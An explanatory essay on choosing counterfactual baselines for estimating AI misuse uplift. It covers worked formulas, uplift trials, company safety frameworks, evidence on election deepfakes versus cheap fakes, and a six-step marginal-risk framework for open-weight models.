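# Choosing the Counterfactual Baseline for Estimates of AI Misuse Uplift

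## What a baseline is and why uplift depends on it

Misuse uplift is how much access to an AI model increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. The tasks that worry researchers and governments most are cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and the making of biological and chemical weapons. People could attempt all of these before chatbots existed, and today they can also turn to a search engine, a library, ready-made software or a person with the right skills. A model that helps with such a task therefore may not make it any easier than it already was. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want safety research to ask whether a model meaningfully increases the harmful things its users can do, as well as whether it ever emits dangerous content.

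Researchers measure a model's uplift or risk against a baseline, which is the world without the model or some version of that world. There are many versions, and the choice among them can change the estimate for the same model from alarming to zero.

Uplift is the difference between a situation in which an attacker has the model and one in which the same attacker, with the same aim, does not. Only one of these situations ever happens. If someone plans a fraud with a chatbot and the fraud succeeds, investigators can read the chat logs, but nobody can observe that person attempting the same fraud without the chatbot. That attempt might have failed, or the person might have found a template on a forum in ten minutes and stolen the same sum. Researchers call the situation that did not happen the counterfactual, and every uplift figure includes an estimate of it.

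### The formula and a worked example

In its simplest form the calculation is a subtraction:

uplift = outcome with the model − outcome with the best alternative otherwise available

The outcome can be any measure of how far the attacker gets, and is often the chance of success. The word "best" is there because an attacker who cannot use the model will use the next most useful thing instead.

Suppose people who try some harmful task with a new model succeed 30% of the time. This figure and the others in the table are invented. The open-weight model in the second row is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

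| Alternative to the new model | Success with the alternative | Success with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 10% | 30% | 20 percentage points |
| An older open-weight model | 25% | 30% | 5 percentage points |
| A paid human helper | 35% | 30% | No gain in success |

All three results are correct, each for a different attacker. The 20 points apply to someone who would otherwise just search the web, the 5 points to someone able to run the older model, and the last row to someone with the money and contacts to hire help. An attacker with all three options would choose the helper, so for that person the new model adds nothing to the chance of success. (The bare subtraction gives minus 5, but nobody has to give up a better option because a worse one has appeared. Strictly, one should also test the helper and the model together, since the pair might beat the helper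 alone.)

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, uses a ladder to illustrate this dependence. Attackers start with some rungs in place, such as expertise, money or equipment, and a model can add only the missing ones. The same model can therefore pose very different levels of risk depending on whether a novice or a state weapons programme uses it.

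Success rates leave out what the attacker pays. The formula has a cost version for this:

fall in cost = cost of reaching the result by the cheapest alternative − cost of reaching the same result with the model

The cheapest alternative is the least expensive way for the attacker to reach the same harmful result without the model under test. For the attacker whose only other route is the human helper, suppose the helper charges $5,000 an attempt and an attempt with the model costs $500 in fees and time. One success costs about $14,300 on average with the helper, at a 35% success rate ($5,000 ÷ 0.35), and about $1,700 with the model, at 30% ($500 ÷ 0.30). The model therefore saves the attacker about $12,600 per success, even though each attempt is slightly less likely to succeed. This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can try again after failing. If the first failure would alert the police,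 the success rate matters far more than the price.

Published guidance and risk models count this sort of gain. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, lists lower cost among the ways a model can add risk, along with greater scale, frequency and effectiveness. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits uplift into three quantities. "Efficacy uplift" is the rise in an attack's probability of success, "volume uplift" is the rise in the number of attacks an attacker can launch, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack larger, richer or better defended victims. In the invented case, efficacy uplift is zero, but volume uplift is large because $10,000 buys two attempts with the helper and twenty with the model.

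Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio to a difference. They divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, which gives 3.0, 1.2 and about 0.86 for the three rows of the table. A ratio has no units, so readers can compare tasks scored on different scales. It also loses information, because a rise from 1% to 3% gives the same 3.0 as a rise from 10% to 30%. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, whether the model lifts success to 2% or to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, which seems sensible, though it doesn't show how large the problem is.

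### Control conditions and baselines

Researchers cannot observe the same person's attempt at a task both with and without AI access, so they estimate the missing result with human uplift studies, experiments that compare people who have access with people who do not. Most are randomised trials, which assign access at random so that the two groups should be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else that affects the result. Any gap between the groups' average results, beyond what luck would produce, is then an estimate of the effect of access.

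*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the control condition from the baseline. The control condition is what the comparison group inside one study may use, and it identifies the effect within that study. The baseline is the reference point for judging how large that effect is, across studies or over time. The 16 specialists interviewed for the paper, who had run such studies or were running them, described wide variation in controls. Some studies restrict the comparison group to basic web search or other non-AI tools, and others give it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee remarked that a result is "always relative to something" because people in a control group always have some technology available.

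The distinction matters as soon as someone uses the result. Suppose a trial of the invented task gives the control group web search and finds an uplift of 20 points. The trial may be flawless, but if the people deciding whether to release the model care about attackers who already use the older open-weight model, they need the uplift over that model, which is 5 points and which the trial had no group to measure. They can run another group, or take the 25% figure for the older model from a different study and hope that its participants and tasks were similar enough.

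Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that the people working without AI have search engines, documentation and other common resources, because unassisted performance would otherwise look worse than it is. They also want a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. This helps researchers see whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's output, but it does not measure uplift.

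### Marginal and absolute risk

Uplift concerns what a person can do, while risk concerns what happens in the world. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability and magnitude of a harm. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total risk from all sources.

To see how uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk relate, suppose that 100 people a year attempt the invented task with web search, and 10 succeed. If they all had the new model, 30 would succeed. Using successes as a rough measure of risk, the absolute risk is 30 successes a year and the marginal risk is 20. If another 100 people try because the model makes the task easier, successes rise to 60 and the marginal risk rises to 50, although the uplift for each person is still 20 percentage points. If the baseline is instead a world in which the same 200 people already have the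 older open-weight model, with its 25% success rate, 50 would have succeeded anyway. The marginal risk of the new model then drops to 10, while the absolute risk stays at 60.

Marginal risk can be small even when total risk is large. Developers and agencies still use marginal risk, partly because it is easier to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for calculating their absolute probability, whereas a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute figures are uncertain. NIST limits its guidelines to the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, and researchers have developed a six-step framework for analysing marginal risk.

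### The baselines in use

Six kinds of baseline appear in studies and company policies, sometimes under the same name.

- No tools. The person works from memory and existing skill. This tends to produce the largest uplift figures and the least realistic ones, since hardly anyone planning a crime gives up search engines first.
- Web search and other ordinary resources. This is the unassisted condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* takes a related reference point, attackers who make little or no use of AI, which leaves them all their usual hacking tools.
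- Human experts. An expert can be the helper whom an attacker might hire, as in the example, or simply a score for the model to beat. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for more rigour and transparency in baselines of the second sort. Even a rigorous one shows only how the model compares with the expert. Whether an attacker could have found and paid such an expert is a separate matter.
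- The world at a past date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, contains an example. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, quotes the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising as AI improves, but it becomes harder to recreate in an experiment each year, because the web of 2021 is no longer there to search.
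- The developer's previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model to compare against, there having been no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Such a comparison isolates the step from one release to the next. It cannot show how far the earlier model had already moved people beyond web search.
- A competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. (A safety framework is a developer's policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.)

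The baselines in this list differ mainly in whether they include modern AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls those that do post-AI baselines and the others pre-AI baselines. Familiar phrases do not always make clear which kind is meant. For example, Amazon's framework refers to material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", and Williams and colleagues note that those tools might include other models.

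### The decisions that use the numbers

Developers consider marginal risk when deciding whether and how to release a model. The decision is hardest to reverse for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) accordingly compared the company's gpt-oss with other open-weight and closed models.

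Uplift estimates also determine which safeguards a model gets. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry needs security controls, and it also needs safeguards against misuse before external release. Such a threshold requires both a baseline and an amount of uplift, and developers have been vaguer about the amount. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework that sets its limits at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and objected that the framework never defines how much uplift is material. Under such a rule, two people could agree on every figure in the invented example and still disagree about whether an uplift of 5 points, or even 20, is material.

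Regulators rely on the same evidence. Paskov and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, the most capable ones, and that state laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. Company policies now also serve as legal documents. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework California requires and the company's public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

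California's law, SB 53, includes a baseline in its definition of "catastrophic risk." According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get that information, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same material, but not to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. The exclusion covers information, but much of what a novice gets from a chatbot is explanation fitted to their questions and mistakes. Courts may have to decide whether such explanation is "substantially similar" to the public facts behind it.

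## What disinformation research shows about low-tech alternatives

Someone who wants voters to believe a false story about a politician can use an AI model to fabricate a video of it. They can also slow down a real video, cut a word out of one, hire an actor, or just write the story and post it. Fact-checkers have logged many fakes of all these kinds, and researchers have tested several kinds against each other. For disinformation, there is therefore evidence about what an attacker would do without AI, while in many other fields this is closer to guesswork.

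### Cheap fakes

A deepfake is deceptive or synthetic media made with AI. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), Paris and Donovan contrast deepfakes with "cheap fakes", which are audiovisual manipulations made with cheap, accessible software or no software at all. Their examples include using Photoshop or lookalikes, speeding up or slowing down footage, and presenting a recording of one event as another. They arranged the techniques on a spectrum by the technical skill required, with more people able to make the fakes that require less skill.

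Data & Society, which published the report, credits the pair with coining the term, but the word was already in use. Some months before the report came out, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic wrote in *About That Pelosi Video* (2019) that people sometimes called such frauds "cheapfakes or shallowfakes".

In May 2019 somebody slowed down a recording of a speech by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, until she sounded drunk. The edit took almost no skill. The video drew more than 2 million views on Facebook, according to KQED's *Deepfake videos pose a threat but dumbfakes may be worse*. The Washington Post warned readers about the edited videos within hours, but this did little to stop them. Chesney and colleagues report a remark by Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, that only 300 people on Twitter had watched the clip before news outlets began covering it. On Twitter at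 least, nearly all of the audience came after that coverage began.

In 2024, someone used the same technique on a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, slowing it so that she seemed to slur her words. In India that year, an editor used jump cuts to remove the word "not" from a clip in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win the election. Some cheap fakes need no editing. Paris and Donovan describe a video that manipulators in India presented as evidence of child kidnapping by misstating when it was made and what it showed. The false claims motivated violence in rural areas.

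### The review of 78 cases

Cases like these prove that crude methods can work, but they don't show how often someone who used AI could have managed without it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, studied that question in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They had predicted in earlier essays that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so they were testing their own forecast.

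The analysis covered all 78 entries in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's database of known uses of AI to create political content during the 2024 elections worldwide. It classified each entry by whether the maker seemed to intend deception. Fabricated footage of a candidate saying something they never said counted as deceptive. Parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question, and a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech counted as non-deceptive. By this test, 39 of the 78 cases involved no deceptive intent. The most common non-deceptive use was campaigning, and in 19 of the 22 campaign uses the apparent aim was to improve campaign material.

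For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed AI videos turned out to have been made cheaply with a hired stage actor.

This approach measures uplift as the cost AI saves in each real case. In the best-known case, New Hampshire voters received a recorded phone call in January 2024 in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Tuquero (2024), *'Not the AI election'*. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that because the call used a fixed recording, a voice impersonator could have supplied it about as easily. If the impersonator had charged $300 (an invented fee within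 their range), AI would have saved $299. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million, and the price of an impersonator would hardly have stopped someone willing to run that risk.

The review could only infer intent from the content, and "a few hundred dollars" is a ceiling judged reasonable, since nobody commissioned the replacements. Alternatives also have drawbacks besides their price. Hiring an impersonator, for example, means that one more person knows about the plan and may talk. AI did not remove that risk in the New Hampshire case, because the consultant hired somebody anyway. The estimates are also for one item at a time, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants thousands.

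### Counts from the 2024 elections

Propagandists mostly hadn't switched to AI for making fakes, as one would expect them to have done if it had made fakes much better or much cheaper in ways that mattered to them. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a long review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, gathered this and other counts from around the world.

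| Who counted | What they counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| News Literacy Project | Misinformation about the 2024 US election | About 6% |
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the 2024 elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Researchers in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Researchers in Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |

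These figures measure slightly different things. The Indian researchers started from messages that had gone viral, whether true or false, while the fact-checkers started from claims somebody thought worth checking. The seven-to-one ratio compares AI items only with cheap fakes, and the 6% compares them with everything in the News Literacy Project's collection. Still, AI content was a small share in every case. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the general election.

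The numbers were low even though the tools were free or nearly free. Simon and Altay argue that this is because AI makes it easier to produce misinformation, which was already easy. Extra AI misinformation does harm only if people see it and it changes what they think or do. Attention is scarce, and Simon and Altay call reaching people "the main bottleneck". People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out because it fits what they already believe, and they don't much care how polished it is. More supply would matter only if there were unmet demand, and Simon and Altay see little sign of that.

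Simon and Altay allow for exceptions where little other information is available. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, for example, a fake audio clip spread widely in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss election fraud. Nobody knows how many votes it changed. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling explain more of the result than the clip does, which is plausible but hard to test for a single election.

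### Experiments that keep the false claim the same

Counts show which methods people choose. To test whether AI makes a fake more effective on the people who see it, researchers keep the false claim the same and vary the format, using the text or cheap-fake group as the control.

Barari, Lucas and Munger ran the largest of the early experiments, described in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and in autumn 2020 surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic primary. For some, the feed also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack ad or only the real news.

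*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, published by Lucas's employer, Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text. The deepfake was very effective compared with no fake at all, but it had zero uplift over a typed version of the same lie. The video made people dislike Warren slightly more than the text and audio did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The video was also not significantly more damaging than the attack ad, a legal substitute that campaigns have used for decades.

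In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) presented fabricated scandals about an innocent politician, involving sex, corruption or prejudice, to 2,085 people. The fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation and people's intention to vote for him or her, but text-only fakes did not. It made no difference whether the videos were deepfakes or cheap fakes, which are made with conventional editing. Deepfakes would therefore show uplift over a text baseline but none over a baseline of conventionally edited video.

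Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, found that the answer can also change with the outcome. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview clip with an accurate caption. The other three saw a post claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, illustrated in one of these ways:

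- the same genuine clip, with nothing false except the caption
- a cheap fake, which spliced in words she had spoken in other interviews
- a deepfake, for which a human voice imitator recorded the false statement and a phone app changed the lip movements to match

People found the deepfake the least credible of the four. It scored 0.32 standard deviations below the cheap fake, a fairly small gap, and 0.63 below the genuine post. But a fake can change the beliefs of people who don't find it convincing. Compared with the genuine post, the cheap fake raised belief that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees by 0.44 standard deviations and the deepfake by 0.30, though the difference between those two could easily be chance. Weikmann and colleagues also measured three other false beliefs, which did not shift.

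The results were different for her reputation. Only the deepfake group rated her integrity significantly lower than the group that saw the genuine post (3.54 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). The cheap-fake group's rating was 3.75, which was not significantly different from the deepfake group's, so the study can't establish whether the deepfake did more harm to her reputation than the cheap fake.

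Several other experiments also had mixed results. Michael Hameleers, in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), reported two in which people found deepfakes less credible than cheap fakes with a similar anti-immigration message, and found neither more credible than text. Hameleers and van der Meer, in *Beyond textual disinformation* (2026), tested 982 Americans on two subjects. Format made no difference for disinformation about the disappearance of flight MH370, but for the Russian invasion of Ukraine, real video taken out of context, which anyone can produce with an old clip and a caption, was more credible than false text or images.

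The harm a smear does to its target may not depend on whether people believe it. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* found that deepfakes with implausible content were less credible than plausible ones but hurt the politician more. In an experiment on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, deepfakes damaged reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. If the attacker's aim is to disgrace someone, a study that measures only credibility is measuring the wrong outcome for estimating uplift.

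All of these experiments put the fake in front of people, so they leave out the problem of finding an audience. They also date quickly. The Warren deepfakes are from 2020 and the von der Leyen one from 2023, and the second combined a phone app with a human mimic. A result of "no better than text" for those videos need not hold for ones made with current tools. (Experiments on AI-written arguments and on conversations with chatbots test something else, namely how persuasive the words are.)

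One study does address who can make a deepfake. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools available online, then compared them with text and synthetic audio on 443 people. The videos planted false memories but were not consistently more effective than plain text, as PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reported. The student gained the ability to make a new kind of fake, but whether that amounts to uplift depends on whether deepfakes do more than text the student could have written without the tools.

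### The case that AI adds more than this

The counts are most likely to miss the best fakes, because fact-checkers record a fake only if someone notices it, and count it as AI only if someone also recognises it as AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their database may have many gaps, but note that a German Marshall Fund list has only 133 entries even though it starts in September 2023. A longer list of that kind doesn't help much with fakes that fooled everybody, or with AI-written posts, which look like any other posts.

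Efforts to restrict AI use may also have helped keep the numbers low. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that bans, detection and public warnings had all mattered. If he is right, the 2024 counts show how much people used AI while companies and legislators were restricting it, so they don't prove that a model without such restrictions would add nothing.

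The most detailed challenge comes from *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections in both places. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, officials and others who defend against manipulation. Those in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who produce content. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues agree that hostile deepfakes of candidates were rare, and that older methods could often achieve the same realism. But they think researchers are wrong to focus on realistic fakes.

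AI's benefit to the makers of disinformation was efficiency. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers spot a paid campaign when people post the same caption repeatedly, whereas ChatGPT's captions vary enough to look like many people wrote them. Campaigns there still paid humans to post, since labour was cheap, and used AI only to vary the captions. Consultants could turn a text message into a video, which fact-checkers find harder to trace, and small teams could work in languages they did not speak. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to traditional ones had long exposed foreign accounts, and AI helps them avoid those mistakes.

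Daepp and colleagues also cite an experiment that compared AI-varied posts with copied-and-pasted ones, the right low-tech alternative for this purpose. People were significantly more likely to take the AI-varied posts as a sign of genuine public agreement. Comparing one deepfake with one doctored photograph would not reveal this kind of uplift.

A hypothetical example shows how both camps can be right about cost. Suppose a fake costs $300 to make by hand and $1 with AI, and putting it before a large audience costs $5,000 either way. One fake costs $5,300 without AI and $5,001 with it, a saving of about 6%. Now suppose the propagandist wants 200 versions for different languages and groups, but still spends only $5,000 on distribution. The total is $65,000 by hand and $5,200 with AI, a saving of 92%. AI cuts the cost of each fake by the same amount in both cases, but production makes up much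 more of the total when there are 200 versions.

Producing 200 versions of a story may achieve no more than producing one if the audience was going to believe it anyway. Daepp and colleagues disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan and with Simon and Altay about distribution. They doubt that it holds back anyone with money, because campaigns in India can hire influencers, pay content farms or message voters directly. They think political deepfakes were rare mainly because the people best placed to make them had reputations and businesses to protect and were afraid of arrest. Indian fact-checkers noticed that use of one voice-cloning service fell when it began charging $1 a month. The sum was trivial, but the payment tied each user to an identifiable account. If this explanation is right, we shouldn't expect the same restraint from an anonymous troll group or from operators abroad.

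That would also explain why AI fakes did spread in fraud and sexual imagery. Scammers are committing a crime with or without AI, so using it adds little to their legal risk, and the makers of "nudifying" apps often work where the law is unclear or unenforced. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four scam videos in their database as a separate problem, noting that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, and they name non-consensual images among the real dangers of AI. Sophistication may matter more in scams because someone deciding whether to send money has good reason to look closely, whereas a voter who already dislikes a candidate may welcome a crude fake.

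Sexual images can hurt the person shown in them even if they persuade no one of anything, so evidence about the demand for political misinformation is of little use in assessing them. Political deepfakes can also devastate a candidate without affecting the election result. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports that the Irish politician Cara Hunter said a malicious deepfake video during her 2022 election campaign almost ended her career.

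### Whether the 2024 ratio still holds

The seven-to-one ratio is for a year when making a convincing AI video still took some effort. Simon and Altay expected this to change, and they grant in a footnote that once a good deepfake takes minutes instead of days, propagandists may see little reason to use crude methods, and that AI material will probably replace some cheap fakes.

There are signs of that in the war in Ukraine. GADMO's *Weinende Soldaten, angebliche Desertion* (2026), an analysis by the news agency AFP, describes a pro-Russian campaign that began in November 2025, during the battle for Pokrovsk. Dozens of hyperrealistic AI images and videos showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering, or weeping as they said recruiters had forced them into the army. Many drew millions of views on TikTok and YouTube.

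A year earlier, the obvious way to make such a video was to hire an actor. In a staged 2024 clip that analysts traced to a Russian network, a woman falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run. Filming one false witness this way is cheap, but filming dozens of them, in uniform and in a ruined city, would be a large and expensive production. The cheapest alternative might be old war footage with a new caption, which can't supply a soldier's confession but may discourage viewers just as much. Nobody has compared how much the two kinds of video discourage viewers, and view counts don't measure that.

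A campaign of this kind also cannot substitute for a count. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes they studied were deceptive, in line with Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half of their 78 cases involved no deceptive intent. But that proportion does not show how many cheap fakes circulated alongside the deepfakes. The 2024 counts also do not cover the 2026 US midterms, so citing the ratio for 2026 requires a count from that year, preferably one that uses the News Literacy Project's definitions. A sharp rise in AI's share would not by itself establish greater harm, since people may have switched from one adequate method to another that is easier to use.

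### What carries over to other harms

Kapoor and Narayanan's method would work for almost any misuse claim. For each actual use of AI they examined, they named a specific substitute and priced it, which is more demanding than noting that bad actors have always had other options. The experiments show that the substitute must also achieve the attacker's goal. Text was as good as video at deceiving people about Warren, but less effective at damaging the politician's reputation in Dan's experiment, so whether text works as well as video depends on what the attacker wants to do.

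For any harm, the uplift from AI also depends on whether attackers lacked what AI supplies. A model that writes a thousand false stories adds little if the hard part is getting anyone to read them. Similarly, more scripts add little for a fraudster who has plenty but can't move stolen money. However, the bottleneck can differ between attackers, and it can shift once AI makes one step easier. In Taiwan, for example, awkward language had been a real obstacle for foreign propagandists, and AI was removing it.

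The reassuring part of the disinformation findings may not apply to other kinds of misuse. Crude fakes succeed because their audience is inclined to believe them, but malicious software has to run, and a weapon that is nearly right may do nothing at all. Help that turns a failed attempt into a working one could therefore be worth far more than a sharper picture is to a propagandist. Election fakes are also public and plentiful enough to count, whereas attempts at biological or chemical attacks are rare and secret, so researchers who want to know how far people would get without a model usually have to set up the comparison themselves.

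## Identifying the attacker and the cheapest alternative

Because a model's uplift differs between attackers, an analyst first has to decide who the attacker is, what result they want, what resources they have, what they could use instead of the model, and which step is most likely to stop them. The order matters because each answer limits the next.

### From the attacker to the bottleneck

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define an attack by its actor, target and method. For cyberattacks, they take the actors from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from hobbyists' attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Combining the five levels with lists of targets and methods gives 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence targets)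 and favour kinds of attack that have been common.

The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Its team kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to provide some uplift. That is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but the nine scenarios therefore don't represent cybercrime in general, and their average uplift would probably be too high an estimate for it.

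A study also needs to define the result the attacker wants. An expert who reviewed a ransomware scenario for Murray and colleagues said that criminals who get about 60% of the data they want often have enough for extortion. A study that counted only complete theft as success would record failures for attackers who had stolen enough to extort their victims, whether or not they used the model.

Resources include money, skill, time and contacts, and they determine which alternatives are realistic. The usual kinds are web search, textbooks, hired help, ready-made services and older AI models. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, give internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals as examples of baseline sources for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those examples suit someone who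 can follow technical writing. For a person with money but no training, hired help may be the more realistic comparison. (Whether novices or experts are the greater worry is itself in dispute in biology.)

The remaining factor is the bottleneck, which two examples with invented figures illustrate. Suppose a propagandist pays an editor $100 for a deceptive clip and spends $10,000 getting people to see it, and AI then cuts the cost of the clip to $5. Now suppose a fraudster wants a different clip for each of 1,000 people and can deliver each one for $1.

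| | Propagandist: one clip, mass audience | Fraudster: 1,000 different clips |
|---|---|---|
| Production by hand | $100 | $100,000 |
| Production with AI | $5 | $5,000 |
| Distribution | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Total by hand | $10,100 | $101,000 |
| Total with AI | $10,005 | $6,000 |
| Saving | 0.9% | 94% |

As with the 200 versions of a fake story, the saving depends on how much of the total cost goes on production:

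share of total cost saved = production's share of the total × proportional cut in production cost

AI cuts the propagandist's total cost by about 0.95% (1% × 95%) and the fraudster's by about 94% (99% × 95%). Even a free clip would save the propagandist only 1%. With a budget of $10,000, the fraudster could reach 99 people using handmade clips or 1,666 using AI ones. At that scale, something else may limit the fraud, such as answering everyone who replies.

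Production can also be a bottleneck because it takes too long. If the editor needs two days and the clip is useful only in the first few hours after a news event, AI lets the propagandist run a campaign that would otherwise have been impossible. Describing that effect as a 0.9% saving would be very misleading.

Murray and colleagues describe a cost-based method by Rodriguez and colleagues that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total estimated resources. By this test, making clips would be a bottleneck for the fraudster but not for the propagandist. Murray and colleagues work mainly with probabilities instead, partly because a single cost figure requires converting time and knowledge into money. In their models, an attack succeeds only if every required step does, so they multiply the steps' chances of success. If attackers already complete a step 85% of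 the time, perfect AI help with it could multiply their overall chance of success by at most 1.18 (1 ÷ 0.85). For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues don't ask experts to estimate AI's effect on steps that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned similar questions into a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The 25 authors include both of the researchers who later reviewed 78 election deepfakes. They adapted the framework from threat modelling, the standard way of thinking through attacks in computer security. It has six steps:

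1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, including their resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm there is without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Compare the open model with existing technology, or with a closed model, and check whether the existing defences would work against the new version of the threat.
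5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Consider how defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve.

The third step can change the uplift estimate even when a model is good at its task. An AI-written phishing email may be more convincing than a human one, but if the spam filter catches both, the attacker gains nothing from the better writing.

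Kapoor and colleagues assessed marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable. People had long been able to make such images with editing software, but users could adapt open models to produce images of a particular person, and non-experts could easily use an adapted model once someone had shared it.

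Kapoor and colleagues gave vulnerability searches their low rating in February 2024, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. By December 2025, Murray and colleagues were describing cyberattacks as a field where AI was already increasing the risk. Anyone citing the 2024 rating now would have to repeat the steps.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies against the framework, one for each kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

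| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Main gap in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing | None | Whether the emails would get past protections in email services and operating systems |
| Malware | None | Similar information online, or help from closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Demand for the content, its real effect and the cost of distributing it |
| Biological weapons | None | Similar information online |
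| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Closed models and other technologies |
| Non-consensual sexual images | Partial | Closed models and image editors |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | None |

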